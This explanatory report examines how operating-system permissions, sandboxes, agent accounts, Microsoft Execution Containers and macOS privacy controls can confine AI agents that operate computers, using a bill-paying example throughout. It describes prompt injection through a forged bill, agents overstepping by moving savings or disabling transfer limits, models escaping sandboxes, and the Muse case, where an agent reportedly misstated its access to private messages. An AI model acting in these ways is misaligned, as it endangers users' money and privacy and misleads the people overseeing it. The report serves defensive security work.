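# Operating-system permissions, sandboxes and accessibility interfaces as controls on AI agents that operate computers and phones

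## How AI agents operate computers and phones, and what the operating system can check

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task by taking actions on a device. Agents now click, type, read screens, run commands and open files on people's own computers and phones. The operating system (Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS) sits between the agent and the hardware, and can refuse an action, limit it, record it, or ask a person before allowing it. How well these controls work depends on how much of the agent's activity the operating system can detect, which varies greatly with how the agent acts.

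Suppose a user tells an agent to find this month's electricity bill in their email and pay it through their banking app. This routine task involves private messages, a document written by an outsider, and money, so most of what can go wrong with agents can go wrong here. This report uses the example throughout.

### The agent loop

A model takes in text and images and produces only text, so it cannot click anything itself. When its text requests an action, an ordinary program called the harness performs the action and passes the result back. In the cycle that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, the harness sends the model the task, runs the actions it requests and returns a screenshot of the updated screen, repeating until the model requests no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for the Claude models, calls this the "agent loop" and lists 17 actions the model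 can request, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on small text, clicking at a pair of pixel coordinates and typing. For the electricity bill, the model might first request a screenshot, then a click on the mail icon, then another screenshot to check whether the mail opened.

Agents can observe a device through screenshots, the structure of web pages, terminal output, and the descriptions of buttons and windows that apps supply for screen readers (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026, *TClone*).

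Every request passes through the harness, which makes it a natural place for a check, but requests are getting larger. Claude can send several actions in one request, and a single batch can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to approve consequential steps to check before each action in the batch. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that drive the desktop. These programs can contain loops and conditions, so their clicks may depend on what is on the screen when they run, though the operating system still receives the clicks one at a time.

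### What an operating system has to work with

A process is a running program. Each process runs under a user account, the identity to which the operating system attaches files and rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the hardware. A process must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, and the kernel can deny the request.

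A permission is a grant, recorded by the operating system, that lets a program use a resource such as files, the screen or another app. In a sandbox, the operating system lets a program reach only listed files, network addresses and functions. Phones put every app in a sandbox by default, while many desktop programs run without one. A container is a sandboxed set of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by hardware-supported virtualization. Sharing a kernel makes containers lighter than virtual machines but less isolated, since a flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the host.

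### Four routes to the same bill

The agent can look for the bill from the command line. The harness starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and searches the mail files for the word "electricity" without displaying anything on the screen. This gives the kernel precise information, because each system call specifies a file, a program or a network address, which the kernel checks against the account's rights and any sandbox limits. But the call doesn't include the purpose of the request, so the request to open a bill is the same whether the agent is going to read it or send it to a stranger.

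The agent can also use the accessibility interface, which operating systems provide so that assistive technology can read and operate the controls of other programs. Each app supplies a tree of its windows and controls with their names, roles and states. The technology site Starry Hope documented a Mac session in which the coding agent Claude Code used this interface through a free tool. The agent found settings by name, pressed buttons without moving the pointer, and read the text "2 tabs open" from a pop-up. macOS checks whether the program using the interface has the accessibility permission. In that session, the agent ran inside a terminal app that held the permission, so macOS had no separate entry for the agent.

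Taking screenshots and injecting input is the most general way for an agent to operate a device, because it works even in "applications that were never built for automation", according to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*. Injecting input means creating taps, clicks or keystrokes in software so that apps receive them as if a person had made them. On Windows, a harness can do this with SendInput, which inserts events directly into the keyboard or mouse input stream, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. A Microsoft developer blog describes SendInput as a backdoor into the mechanism that the keyboard and mouse drivers use, and adds that the function has no information about what the input will do.

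Windows gives each process an integrity level, a label for how far the system trusts it, and lets a program inject input only into programs at an equal or lower level. But ordinary productivity programs run at the same medium level, as Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* states that the barrier does not affect messages between programs at the same level. The check therefore stops an ordinary harness from injecting input into programs running as administrator, but not into the user's mail program. The input event also identifies a click only by its button and position, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. To learn that the click lands on a button marked "Pay", the operating system would have to look up that position in the accessibility tree, which would work only if the bank's developers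 had labelled the button properly.

The last route is the app function, an operation that an app publishes in structured form so that an agent can call it without using the screen. A banking app might publish "pay a bill", which takes a payee and an amount. If the call passes through the operating system, the system can check which program is calling which app and read the payee and the amount. macOS has long had a similar but coarser mechanism, the Automation permission described in Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac*, which lets one app use another's features. Many agents instead get their functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. These calls run between the harness and the tool's own server program, so the operating system can detect that two processes are exchanging data but has no built-in way to interpret it. Shivam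 (2026) points out in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that a model with no direct access to a computer's files can gain access through such a tool.

| Route | What the operating system checks | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and files | Rights of the user account; limits of any sandbox | File paths, programs started, network addresses |
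| Accessibility interface | A permission for the whole program (macOS, Android); integrity level (Windows) | Target app, name of the control, action |
| Screenshots with injected input | Screen-capture and accessibility permissions (macOS); integrity level (Windows) | Program responsible, coordinates, keystrokes |
| App functions | Whether this program may call that app | Function, payee and amount, if the call goes through the operating system |

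App functions look like by far the best option for oversight, but they exist only where an app's developer has built them. Today, an agent that has to pay a bill will often use the screen instead.

### Why the accessibility grant is so broad

A blind person needs a screen reader to read every window, and a person who cannot hold a mouse needs software that can press any button. If the interface left out banking apps, these people could not use them. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* states that such programs have to cross the boundaries between processes, retrieve information from other applications and "drive" them on the user's behalf. Some also need to reach windows that run with higher privileges than their own. Windows allows this through a special flag, available only to signed programs in a protected folder, and Microsoft tells developers not to use it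 for anything other than assistive technology.

Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that an app with accessibility access gets the user's contacts, calendar and other information, as well as control of the Mac.

On Android, criminals were using the accessibility interface years before AI agents were. MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists malware that uses accessibility functions to steal money through PayPal by simulating taps, or to grant itself more permissions. The same entry notes that password managers legitimately use this method to fill in text fields. A bill-paying agent would make much the same calls as the malware and the password managers, so it is hard to tell good programs from bad ones by looking at the calls.

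### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Accessibility permission is an extreme case of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. On Unix, a program that asks to open a file presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. An agent that runs under the user's account therefore has access to the tax returns and saved passwords as well as the mail, whether or not it needs them to deal with the electricity bill.

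Huang and colleagues compared the access available on a computer with the access used during tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Both an agent and people doing the same tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a share of the files that was orders of magnitude smaller. This is good evidence that agents have far more access than they use, but weaker evidence that the excess is easy to remove, because the study measured use after the tasks were over, and permissions have to be set correctly before a task starts.

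Giving a program more access than it needs becomes dangerous when someone else can influence how it uses that access. The standard example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, is a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

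No check failed, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. This made it a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and did not have one. In the bill example, the equivalent would be a token that authorizes one payment to one electricity company.

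Security writers now apply the story to AI agents. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". An agent is in a worse position than the compiler in one respect, because its language model receives the user's request and the text of the bill in one stream. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output, and a programmer could have marked each with the authority it should use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents of the OpenClaw type, which users run on their own machines and extend with third-party skills, and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted material into a shared context.

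### Three ways to lose the money

The most obvious way an agent can cause harm is by making a mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the result. Such an agent might pay last month's bill or report a payment that never went through. If the agent uses a shell, a mistaken command can delete a folder.

Hijacking an agent is a form of the confused deputy problem. In prompt injection, the model treats text or images in the material it reads as instructions. The bill might contain a notice to the assistant, perhaps in tiny print, that the company has changed banks and payments must now go to a different account. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances follows commands in content even against the user's instructions. The company trains the model to resist and runs classifiers (automated detectors) over screenshots, which prompt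 the model to check whether a suspicious instruction came from the user. It still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions, so it evidently does not regard the classifiers as complete protection.

An agent may also pursue something its user did not want, even without an attacker or a mistake. If the account has too little money to pay the bill, the agent might move money out of savings or turn off a setting that blocks large transfers in order to finish the task. A more troubling case is a model that has developed aims of its own in training and could use the bill payment as an opportunity to gain access.

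The operating system can't always distinguish an agent that has made a mistake from one that has been hijacked or is pursuing its own aim. A transfer to the wrong account produces the same taps whether the agent misread a digit, believed a forged notice or meant to do it. If the system refuses an action, a mistaken agent may well stop or repeat the mistake. A hijacked agent, or one with its own aim, may look for another way in, so controls have to withstand attempts to get around them.

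### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) made much the same distinction for the US Air Force. Designers at the time had assumed a friendly environment, so their controls contained accidents but did little against a malicious person with a legitimate account. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may use. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Half a century later, these requirements appear almost word for word in the US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*.

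Anderson applied these tests to a commercial operating system of the time, and it failed. Its memory checks switched off while its supervisor program was running, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify. The Linux kernel's source code now runs to tens of millions of lines, so no mainstream system as a whole comes close to passing the third test, though a small component inside one might.

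A harness is poorly protected against tampering. Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel that controls what it can do. In all four of the agents they examined, however, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code therefore has a good chance of taking over the access controls too. The main argument for putting controls in the operating system is that its checks run outside the agent's process.

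The 1972 design assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times. An agent running under its user's account breaks that assumption. When the agent tries to read the user's mail, the monitor checks the user's rights and allows the request because the user has permission.

### Following the payment

The operating system can first limit an agent before the task starts, by setting the identity it runs under. An agent running under the user's own account can open everything the user can. If it runs under a separate account or in a virtual machine, it starts with little access, and someone has to give it access to the user's mail and banking app.

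Next the agent looks for the bill. The operating system can refuse access to the mail files, the accessibility tree or the screen, or ask the user first. It can rarely limit access to one message, because it controls access to files and windows, while the mail app manages individual messages. A screenshot of the inbox also includes every other visible subject line. If the model runs on a company's servers, that screenshot leaves the device. The operating system can restrict which network addresses the harness may contact, which would stop it from sending the screenshot directly to a stranger, but it cannot easily inspect an encrypted connection to the model's provider.

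The model then reads the bill. If the bill contains a forged change of bank details, the operating system cannot detect the model accepting it, because no system call corresponds to that step. The operating system can only counter prompt injection earlier, by limiting what the agent can reach, or later, when the agent acts.

Suppose an agent opens a banking app because its task requires it. The operating system can limit the agent to a list of allowed apps, which works regardless of the agent's motives, but doesn't help here because the list has to include the banking app. When the agent fills in a form, the system could block all software-generated input to that app, or it could tell the app that a program made the taps and let the bank decide how to respond.

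The operating system's check is strongest just before the payment goes through, when it can show a prompt that the agent's own input cannot reach. Windows does this for administrative changes by running the consent dialog at a higher integrity level, so that malicious software cannot simulate the user's answer. In the Mac sessions that Starry Hope described, the agent twice reached a macOS password sheet and stopped. It was following instructions to stop there, but the tool could not have typed into the password field anyway.

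When an agent makes a payment through an app function, the system can show the payee and the amount in such a prompt. When the agent injects clicks, the system has only their coordinates, and the bank's app would have to supply the payment details. Those details must also stay the same between approval and action. Sample code from OpenAI tests a click again immediately before performing it, because the page may have changed. The person approving the payment still has to notice if the account number shown belongs to a thief.

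After an agent acts, the operating system can keep a log, withdraw the permission or end the process. It may also be able to undo some of the damage. The system that Huang and colleagues built can return a whole desktop, including its files, windows and running programs, to an earlier version, but this does not reverse a payment the bank has already sent.

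## The case for confining agents in their own accounts, containers and virtual machines

The reason to confine an agent is that nobody can yet guarantee how its model will behave. If a model resists a planted instruction 99 times out of 100, an attacker who sends the same forged bill to a thousand of its users will still get about ten payments. A file permission does not depend on the model's judgement. If the agent's process has no right to open the user's tax returns, the kernel blocks every attempt to open them, whatever prompted the attempt.

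Microsoft now states this view strongly. Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted" wherever they come from, according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security and safety implications*. Gallot's reason was that models are easily swayed, not that they are malicious. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wants companies to treat models like insider risks, the security term for people whose legitimate access makes their mistakes dangerous (Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026)). In academic research, Pirch and colleagues similarly propose treating the model as an untrusted user.

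Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that agents need little of what is on a computer. Confinement could therefore exclude nearly everything on the machine without affecting a typical task, provided someone draws the boundary in the right place.

A boundary may also let people leave an agent unsupervised for longer. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a trade-off between safety and autonomy in Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent that helps run cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software environment around it.

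### An account for the agent

The simplest way to remove ambient authority is to give the agent its own user account. Every Windows account has a security identifier, and every file has an access control list that pairs identifiers with rights such as reading and writing. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's identifiers against the list. Few of the lists for another person's files include a new account, so the agent starts with almost no access to them. Families who share a computer have relied on this mechanism for decades.

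In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft announced agent accounts and the agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop for the agent. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary apps. The apps it opens run under the agent account, so Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as a reference monitor requires.

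The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). An agent in the workspace can use any app installed for all users and can request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six. Later preview builds ask for consent, and the user can choose for each agent whether Windows always allows access, asks every time or never allows it.

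These choices apply to all six folders as a group. An agent that needs an electricity bill from Downloads also gets access to everything in Documents, which for many people includes tax returns. The arrangement protects saved passwords and browser logins better, because browsers keep these elsewhere in the user's profile. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it still described agent workspaces as experimental in October 2026.

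### Microsoft Execution Containers

A separate account and desktop is more than an agent needs to run a short script. Microsoft's more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), offers several levels of confinement under one set of rules. Microsoft previewed it in June 2026 and released it for Windows 11 on 7 October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and the system limits the task to that list. Microsoft argues in its release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so the agent can't edit the list.

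The French technology site Clubic describes four types of container:

- Process containers are the lightest. They restrict a program without giving it a separate desktop, and suit jobs such as running code that a model has just written. They work on Windows 11, macOS and Linux.
- Session containers exist only on Windows. They give the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard for long tasks that involve other apps.
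- Linux containers run Linux development tools on Windows 11 through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL).
- Micro-VMs are small virtual machines for riskier work, and are still experimental.

In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft explains that a separate session protects against input injection, fake windows, and data leaks between the agent and the user. When an agent is confined to its own session, its clicks don't reach the user's desktop.

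### A policy for repairing a website

Microsoft's release post uses the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the configuration of the live server, but it should not change it. MXC policies use JSON, a text format for structured data. With the field names from the sample code that Microsoft published for the preview, the main part of a policy for this job might look like this:

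```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\tools", "D:\\server-config"],
    "readwritePaths": ["D:\\shop-website"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

The agent can read two folders and change a third. It has no network access and must finish within ten minutes. Suppose the site's checkout page has stopped working, and the agent makes four requests while trying to repair it.

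| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the checkout page in the website folder | Allowed | The folder is on the read-write list |
| Read the server configuration to see how the site connects to its payment service | Allowed | The folder is on the read-only list |
| Edit the configuration, because that would be the quickest repair | Refused | Read-only access does not include the right to write |
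| Download a newer version of a code library that the page uses | Refused | The policy blocks outgoing connections |

The container is designed to block the edit to the configuration, even though the edit might have worked. Microsoft argues that an action can make sense given what the agent knows and still go beyond what the developer meant to authorize. The container blocks such an action without any assessment of whether it is a good idea.

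The refused download is different because the agent may well have needed the library. Here the developer made the policy too strict and will have to change it.

The permitted rewrite of the checkout page is potentially the most dangerous of the four. A hijacked agent could add code that sends customers' card numbers to a thief, and the container would allow it because the policy restricts which files the agent may change, not what it writes in them. The code would start stealing card numbers once the developer published it to the live server, so someone still has to review the agent's work.

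### Finding out what an agent needs

Developers can run a container in one of three modes, according to Clubic. Enforcement mode blocks everything the policy does not allow. Learning mode does the same and records each refusal in a report. Permissive mode records operations the policy does not allow but lets them through, although the rest of Windows security still applies. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

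Trial runs in permissive mode make it easier to set permissions correctly before a task starts, because the developer can write the policy from the results. In the website example, a trial run would have shown the attempted download, and the developer could have decided whether to allow it before using the policy for real work.

This should work best for jobs that repeat. Microsoft notes in its June post that agents often generate new code for each prompt, so ten trial runs can easily miss a file that the eleventh task needs. In permissive mode, a planted instruction could also hijack the agent during a trial. The attacker's server would then appear in the report alongside the legitimate ones, and a careless developer could add it to the policy. It makes sense to run such trials on data that nobody would mind losing. IlSoftware.it similarly suggests testing a container with a folder that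 has no confidential files in it.

### How the kernel applies the limits

On Windows, process containers rely on AppContainer, a sandbox Microsoft originally built for apps from its store. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) read the source code to trace how the preview version used AppContainer.

MXC first obtains a security identifier for the container, similar to a user account's. The container starts with almost no access, and named capabilities add broad types of access, such as the ability to make outgoing connections. The strongest method for granting access to particular folders is a new Windows function that builds the whole sandbox from a policy description. Where this function is missing, the standard preview build adds the container's identifier to the folders' access control lists and removes it afterwards. MXC can also create firewall rules that apply only to that identifier,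 so blocking an address for the agent does not block it for the user's browser.

MXC then creates the process in a suspended state and gives it a fresh set of environment variables. These are settings that one program normally passes to the next, and developers often keep passwords in them. MXC also limits the process's use of the clipboard and other parts of the user interface before letting it run, so the agent's code never runs without restrictions. On recent builds of Windows, one of the available limits blocks input injection, including injection that integrity levels would allow.

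Session containers use the agent account as the boundary. Windows creates the account, runs the agent's work under it and shares the listed folders with it. Sharing a folder shares everything inside it, so a request for a whole drive would have given the agent nearly all the files on it. The preview code therefore dropped requests for drives, the Windows folder and a few other top-level folders. Its programmers described this as an emergency measure until Microsoft could change the underlying Windows function.

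Seatbelt is the macOS equivalent of AppContainer. A program gives the kernel a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel applies that profile to the program and every process it starts. The program cannot remove the profile later.

Linux has several smaller mechanisms that developers combine. Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the network or the list of running programs. Bubblewrap, a small tool, uses namespaces to build a nearly empty file tree and attach only chosen folders to it. If the user's tax returns are outside those folders, a program inside that tries to open them gets a "no such file" error.

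Seccomp filters system calls. It can stop a program from opening any network connections, for example, but it can't allow or block a request based on a file's name, because the filter receives only the memory address of the name. Landlock adds control over file access by letting an ordinary program give up access to everything except listed folders, for itself and any process it starts, without an administrator's help.

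These mechanisms differ even when they share a policy format. In the preview, for instance, developers could list forbidden folders for some systems but not yet for Windows. Microsoft also warned developers not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary.

### How much of an agent goes inside

Coding agents were among the first to use these mechanisms, since most of their work is running commands. Holmwood reports that the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and a combination of Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a complete Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, and seccomp and a list of permitted network addresses restrict it further.

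GitHub Copilot uses MXC process containers on Windows. According to IlSoftware.it, users can turn them on through a per-project setting called "Sandbox new sessions" in the Copilot app, or with the `/sandbox` command in the command-line version. Codex, OpenClaw and Replit also supported MXC by the October release. Microsoft listed Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity among the products that would follow.

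A product can support MXC and still leave much of the agent outside the container, because developers can choose to confine the code that a model generates, a single plugin, the harness or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* outlines a coding agent that runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. This keeps the agent convenient to use and limits what its commands can do. But the harness also reads untrusted text, and Pirch and colleagues found that it can be poorly protected. If an attacker takes over a harness that runs outside the container with the user's rights, confining its commands won't help much, which is a reason to prefer confining the whole agent.

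Windows also does not put agents into containers automatically. Clubic notes that the protection depends on whether each app's developer adopts MXC and on which tasks the app isolates. An agent whose developer doesn't adopt MXC still runs with the full access of the user's account.

### Separate machines

Process containers have the weakness of any sandbox that shares the host's kernel. In its June post, Microsoft mentions research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. It proposes using micro-VMs, which take fewer resources than full virtual machines. The preview of MXC could also start Windows Sandbox, a complete copy of Windows in a virtual machine that disappears after use.

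An organization can move the agent off the user's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June 2026, gives an agent a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. The user's own files are not on that computer, and the organization can discard it if an attacker takes control of it. A person at home can do something similar with a spare computer. Microsoft has made it easier to set up small PCs that only run agents, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026).

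Running an agent on a separate machine protects the user's computer better than any container on that computer can, but it doesn't protect the accounts the user signs in to on the separate machine. If the user's mail is open on a mini-PC, a forged notice in a bill can get the agent to forward private messages as easily as it could on a laptop.

### Rules set by an employer

A company may not want to rely on the limits an agent's developer has chosen. When Microsoft released MXC in October, it said two more controls were coming soon. Intune, its service for managing company devices, would let administrators set their own restrictions on process containers, independently of the developer's. Entra, its identity service, would help distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's.

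Nair (2026) reported in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that the Intune controls had reached private preview by 20 November. An administrator could apply a policy to every known agent that used MXC or only to chosen ones, and could deny access to folders or make them read-only or read-write. The preview covered process containers, and the policies could not confine agents that did not use MXC. Intune's controls for Linux containers were further along, and administrators could already turn the feature off or restrict the sources of container images (the packages from which containers start), according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026). Microsoft's security software could also connect activity inside a Linux container to the Windows computer running it.

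Nair gives an example of why identity matters. A company blocks an employee from its systems because their laptop fails a security check, but an agent may get around the block when the employee asks it to fetch something from their inbox. Separate identities also let a company cut off the access of an agent it suspects while the employee carries on working.

In October, Microsoft was extending its Entra agent identities to agents that run on local computers, Help Net Security reported. It had also announced Dynamic Permissions, which would give an agent only the access needed for an approved task and withdraw it when the task ended. An agent could never receive more authority than its user had. A permission tied to one task is much closer to Hardy's capability than a standing list of folders, so this may be the more important of the two developments. But the system is for organizations with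 administrators. Someone who installs an agent on their own laptop mostly depends on the containment its developer built in.

### What a confined agent cannot do

Confinement suits website repair unusually well, because nearly everything the agent needs is in one project folder. Holmwood observes that an agent running under a separate Windows account has no access by default to the user's profile, settings or login, or to the secrets that Windows encrypts for that user. This keeps the agent away from the user's saved passwords. But it makes confinement less suitable for a task like paying the electricity bill, because the agent starts without the user's mail and with a browser that is not signed in to the bank.

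To make the agent useful, the user has to sign it in to their mail and bank account. The container still protects the tax returns and the rest of the computer, but a hijacked agent can reach those two accounts, which are what a thief wants most. Help Net Security makes the same point about Microsoft's task-based permissions, noting that an agent with appropriate access can still come across a malicious instruction in a document.

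Narrower permissions would help, such as permission to read one message or to pay one company up to a fixed amount, but the mail service and the bank would have to set most of these limits.

The user can also save the bill in a shared folder, have the agent read it and prepare the payment details, then sign in to the bank and send the money themselves. The agent has no access to the user's mail or bank account, so it can't leak the mail or empty the account. But the user still has to find the bill, check the account number and make the payment, which is most of the job they wanted the agent to do.

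## The case for letting an informed user decide

To pay an electricity bill, an agent needs access to the user's mail and bank account. One view is that the computer's owner should decide whether to grant it, because the owner knows what is on the machine, how much help they want and what they stand to lose. An operating-system vendor has to write one rule for everybody. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, puts the number of Mac users at around 150 million. A ban would protect those who keep years of private messages on their only computer, but it would only get in the way of those who test agents on a spare Mac mini with nothing on it.

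A ban may not keep the agent out either. If macOS blocked an agent from the Mail app, a determined user could give the agent the password to the mailbox. The agent would then sign in over the network, and there would be no permission for macOS to record or withdraw.

Apple has long left such choices to Mac users. In *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*, Snell (2026) recalls a member of Apple's security team promising in 2018 that Apple would never stop Mac users from running any code they wanted. Apple has instead made risky choices harder. In macOS 26.4, it began blocking some suspicious commands that people paste into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. The check is more lenient on Macs with developer tools installed, since their owners probably know what they are doing.

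The strongest form of this view still requires the operating system to block an agent until the user explicitly grants it access, and the user to understand what they are allowing. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* similarly describes the company's policy as "full transparency, consent, and control". Apple is stricter on the iPhone, where Gruber notes that no permission lets another company's app read the user's email or iMessages (the European Union wants to change this). The Mac is therefore the better test of whether informed choice works.

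### How macOS records a decision

Apple calls the Mac's permission system Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes what happens when an app tries to list or read the files in a protected folder such as Documents. The request goes to a system service called sandboxd, which handles ordinary apps as well as sandboxed ones. Sandboxd queries TCC, which looks for a decision in its database, checks the app's signature and returns whether the app may continue. TCC first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access, the permission that opens nearly all files on a Mac. If the user has not yet made a decision about a folder like Documents, macOS can show a dialog asking for one.

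macOS doesn't ask when the user picks a file in the standard Open dialog or drags it onto an app, because it treats the choice as permission. A separate system process displays the list of files, and the app receives only the one the user chose. This is close to Hardy's capability, since a single act both identifies the file and authorizes its use. It is probably the safest way to give an agent a bill.

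However, the settings screen does not always show which apps can read protected folders. In April 2026, The Eclectic Light Company showed that an app could read a protected folder while the Privacy & Security settings listed its access as off. TCC's folder controls also covered only reading, so in macOS 26.4 an app without permission to read Documents could still save a file there if the ordinary file permissions allowed it.

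When a program has no windows of its own, TCC assigns responsibility for it to an app. It finds that app by following what The Eclectic Light Company calls the attribution chain, from the program back to the app that started it. A command-line tool run from Terminal therefore uses Terminal's permissions. If a different app starts the same tool, the tool uses that app's permissions, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains.

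This is why macOS had no separate entry for the coding agent in Starry Hope's session. It also means a user can give an agent access without deciding to. Someone who gave Full Disk Access to Terminal last year for a backup script has also given it to any agent they start from Terminal today.

### What the two broad permissions open

With macOS Mojave in 2018, Apple made apps ask separately for access to contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. It also began protecting Mail, Messages and Safari data, but without a separate prompt for each, according to TidBITS's *Mojave's New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018). An app that wanted data from any of those three had to be on the Full Disk Access list.

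Full Disk Access was reasonable for backup programs, which have to copy everything. It also opens Time Machine backups and some administrative settings, Shivam reports, and an app cannot grant it to itself. But an agent that needs only the user's messages has to ask for the same permission as a backup program. The permission was also fairly easy to get. When macOS blocked an app from reading protected data, it could add the app to the Full Disk Access list with the switch off, as IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* describes. The developer then only had to send the user to that screen and ask them to turn the switch on.

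Full Disk Access does not override ordinary file permissions, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). Even with this access, an agent running in its own account could not open another user's private files.

The Accessibility permission lets an app control other apps. An agent that has it but lacks Full Disk Access can't open the files in which Mail stores messages. It can still open Mail and read the messages on the screen, which is slower but gives it much the same information.

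### Tighter defaults in macOS 27

macOS 27, also known as Golden Gate, made it harder for apps to read each other's data. Previously, an app that tried to open files in another developer's protected app folders triggered a prompt. The attempt now fails without one, and the user has to go into the settings to allow it, as *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains. This prevents a hurried user from clicking "Allow", but the user may never learn that there was a choice to make. The app may also treat the refusal as a missing file, so an agent could report that there is no bill when macOS has simply blocked it from looking.

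Apple also extended this protection to selected apps that do not run in a sandbox. One user found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager, according to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. Another complained that the Firefox folder contains files people are supposed to edit by hand, and that users should be able to opt out.

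macOS 27 made a less visible change that matters more for letting the user decide. It moved the user's database of TCC decisions to a place that programs with Full Disk Access cannot modify. Previously, an attacker with that permission alone could change the user's other privacy settings. The new location does not protect users who have turned off System Integrity Protection, the feature that guards core parts of macOS.

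Apple also gave employees more say over company Macs. Employers could once use a management profile to grant an app the Accessibility permission, but macOS 27 removed that ability, an Apple engineer confirmed in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. In the replacement Apple describes, the employee sees the organization's name, the app and the reason for the request, and can accept the employer's choices all at once or answer the usual prompts one by one.

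macOS 27 renamed the Accessibility permission "Device Control and Data Access". In version 27.2, Apple's description of this single setting included sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The new name describes the permission more accurately, but the user still had to accept or refuse all of these capabilities together.

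### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was testing it on a Mac mini and an iPhone when Muse suggested turning a conversation he was having in Messages into a column. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing to let Muse read his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

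When Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it said it had seen notifications on the Mac and had no access to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reported that he then discovered Muse had been syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. It says Muse can read them only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector.

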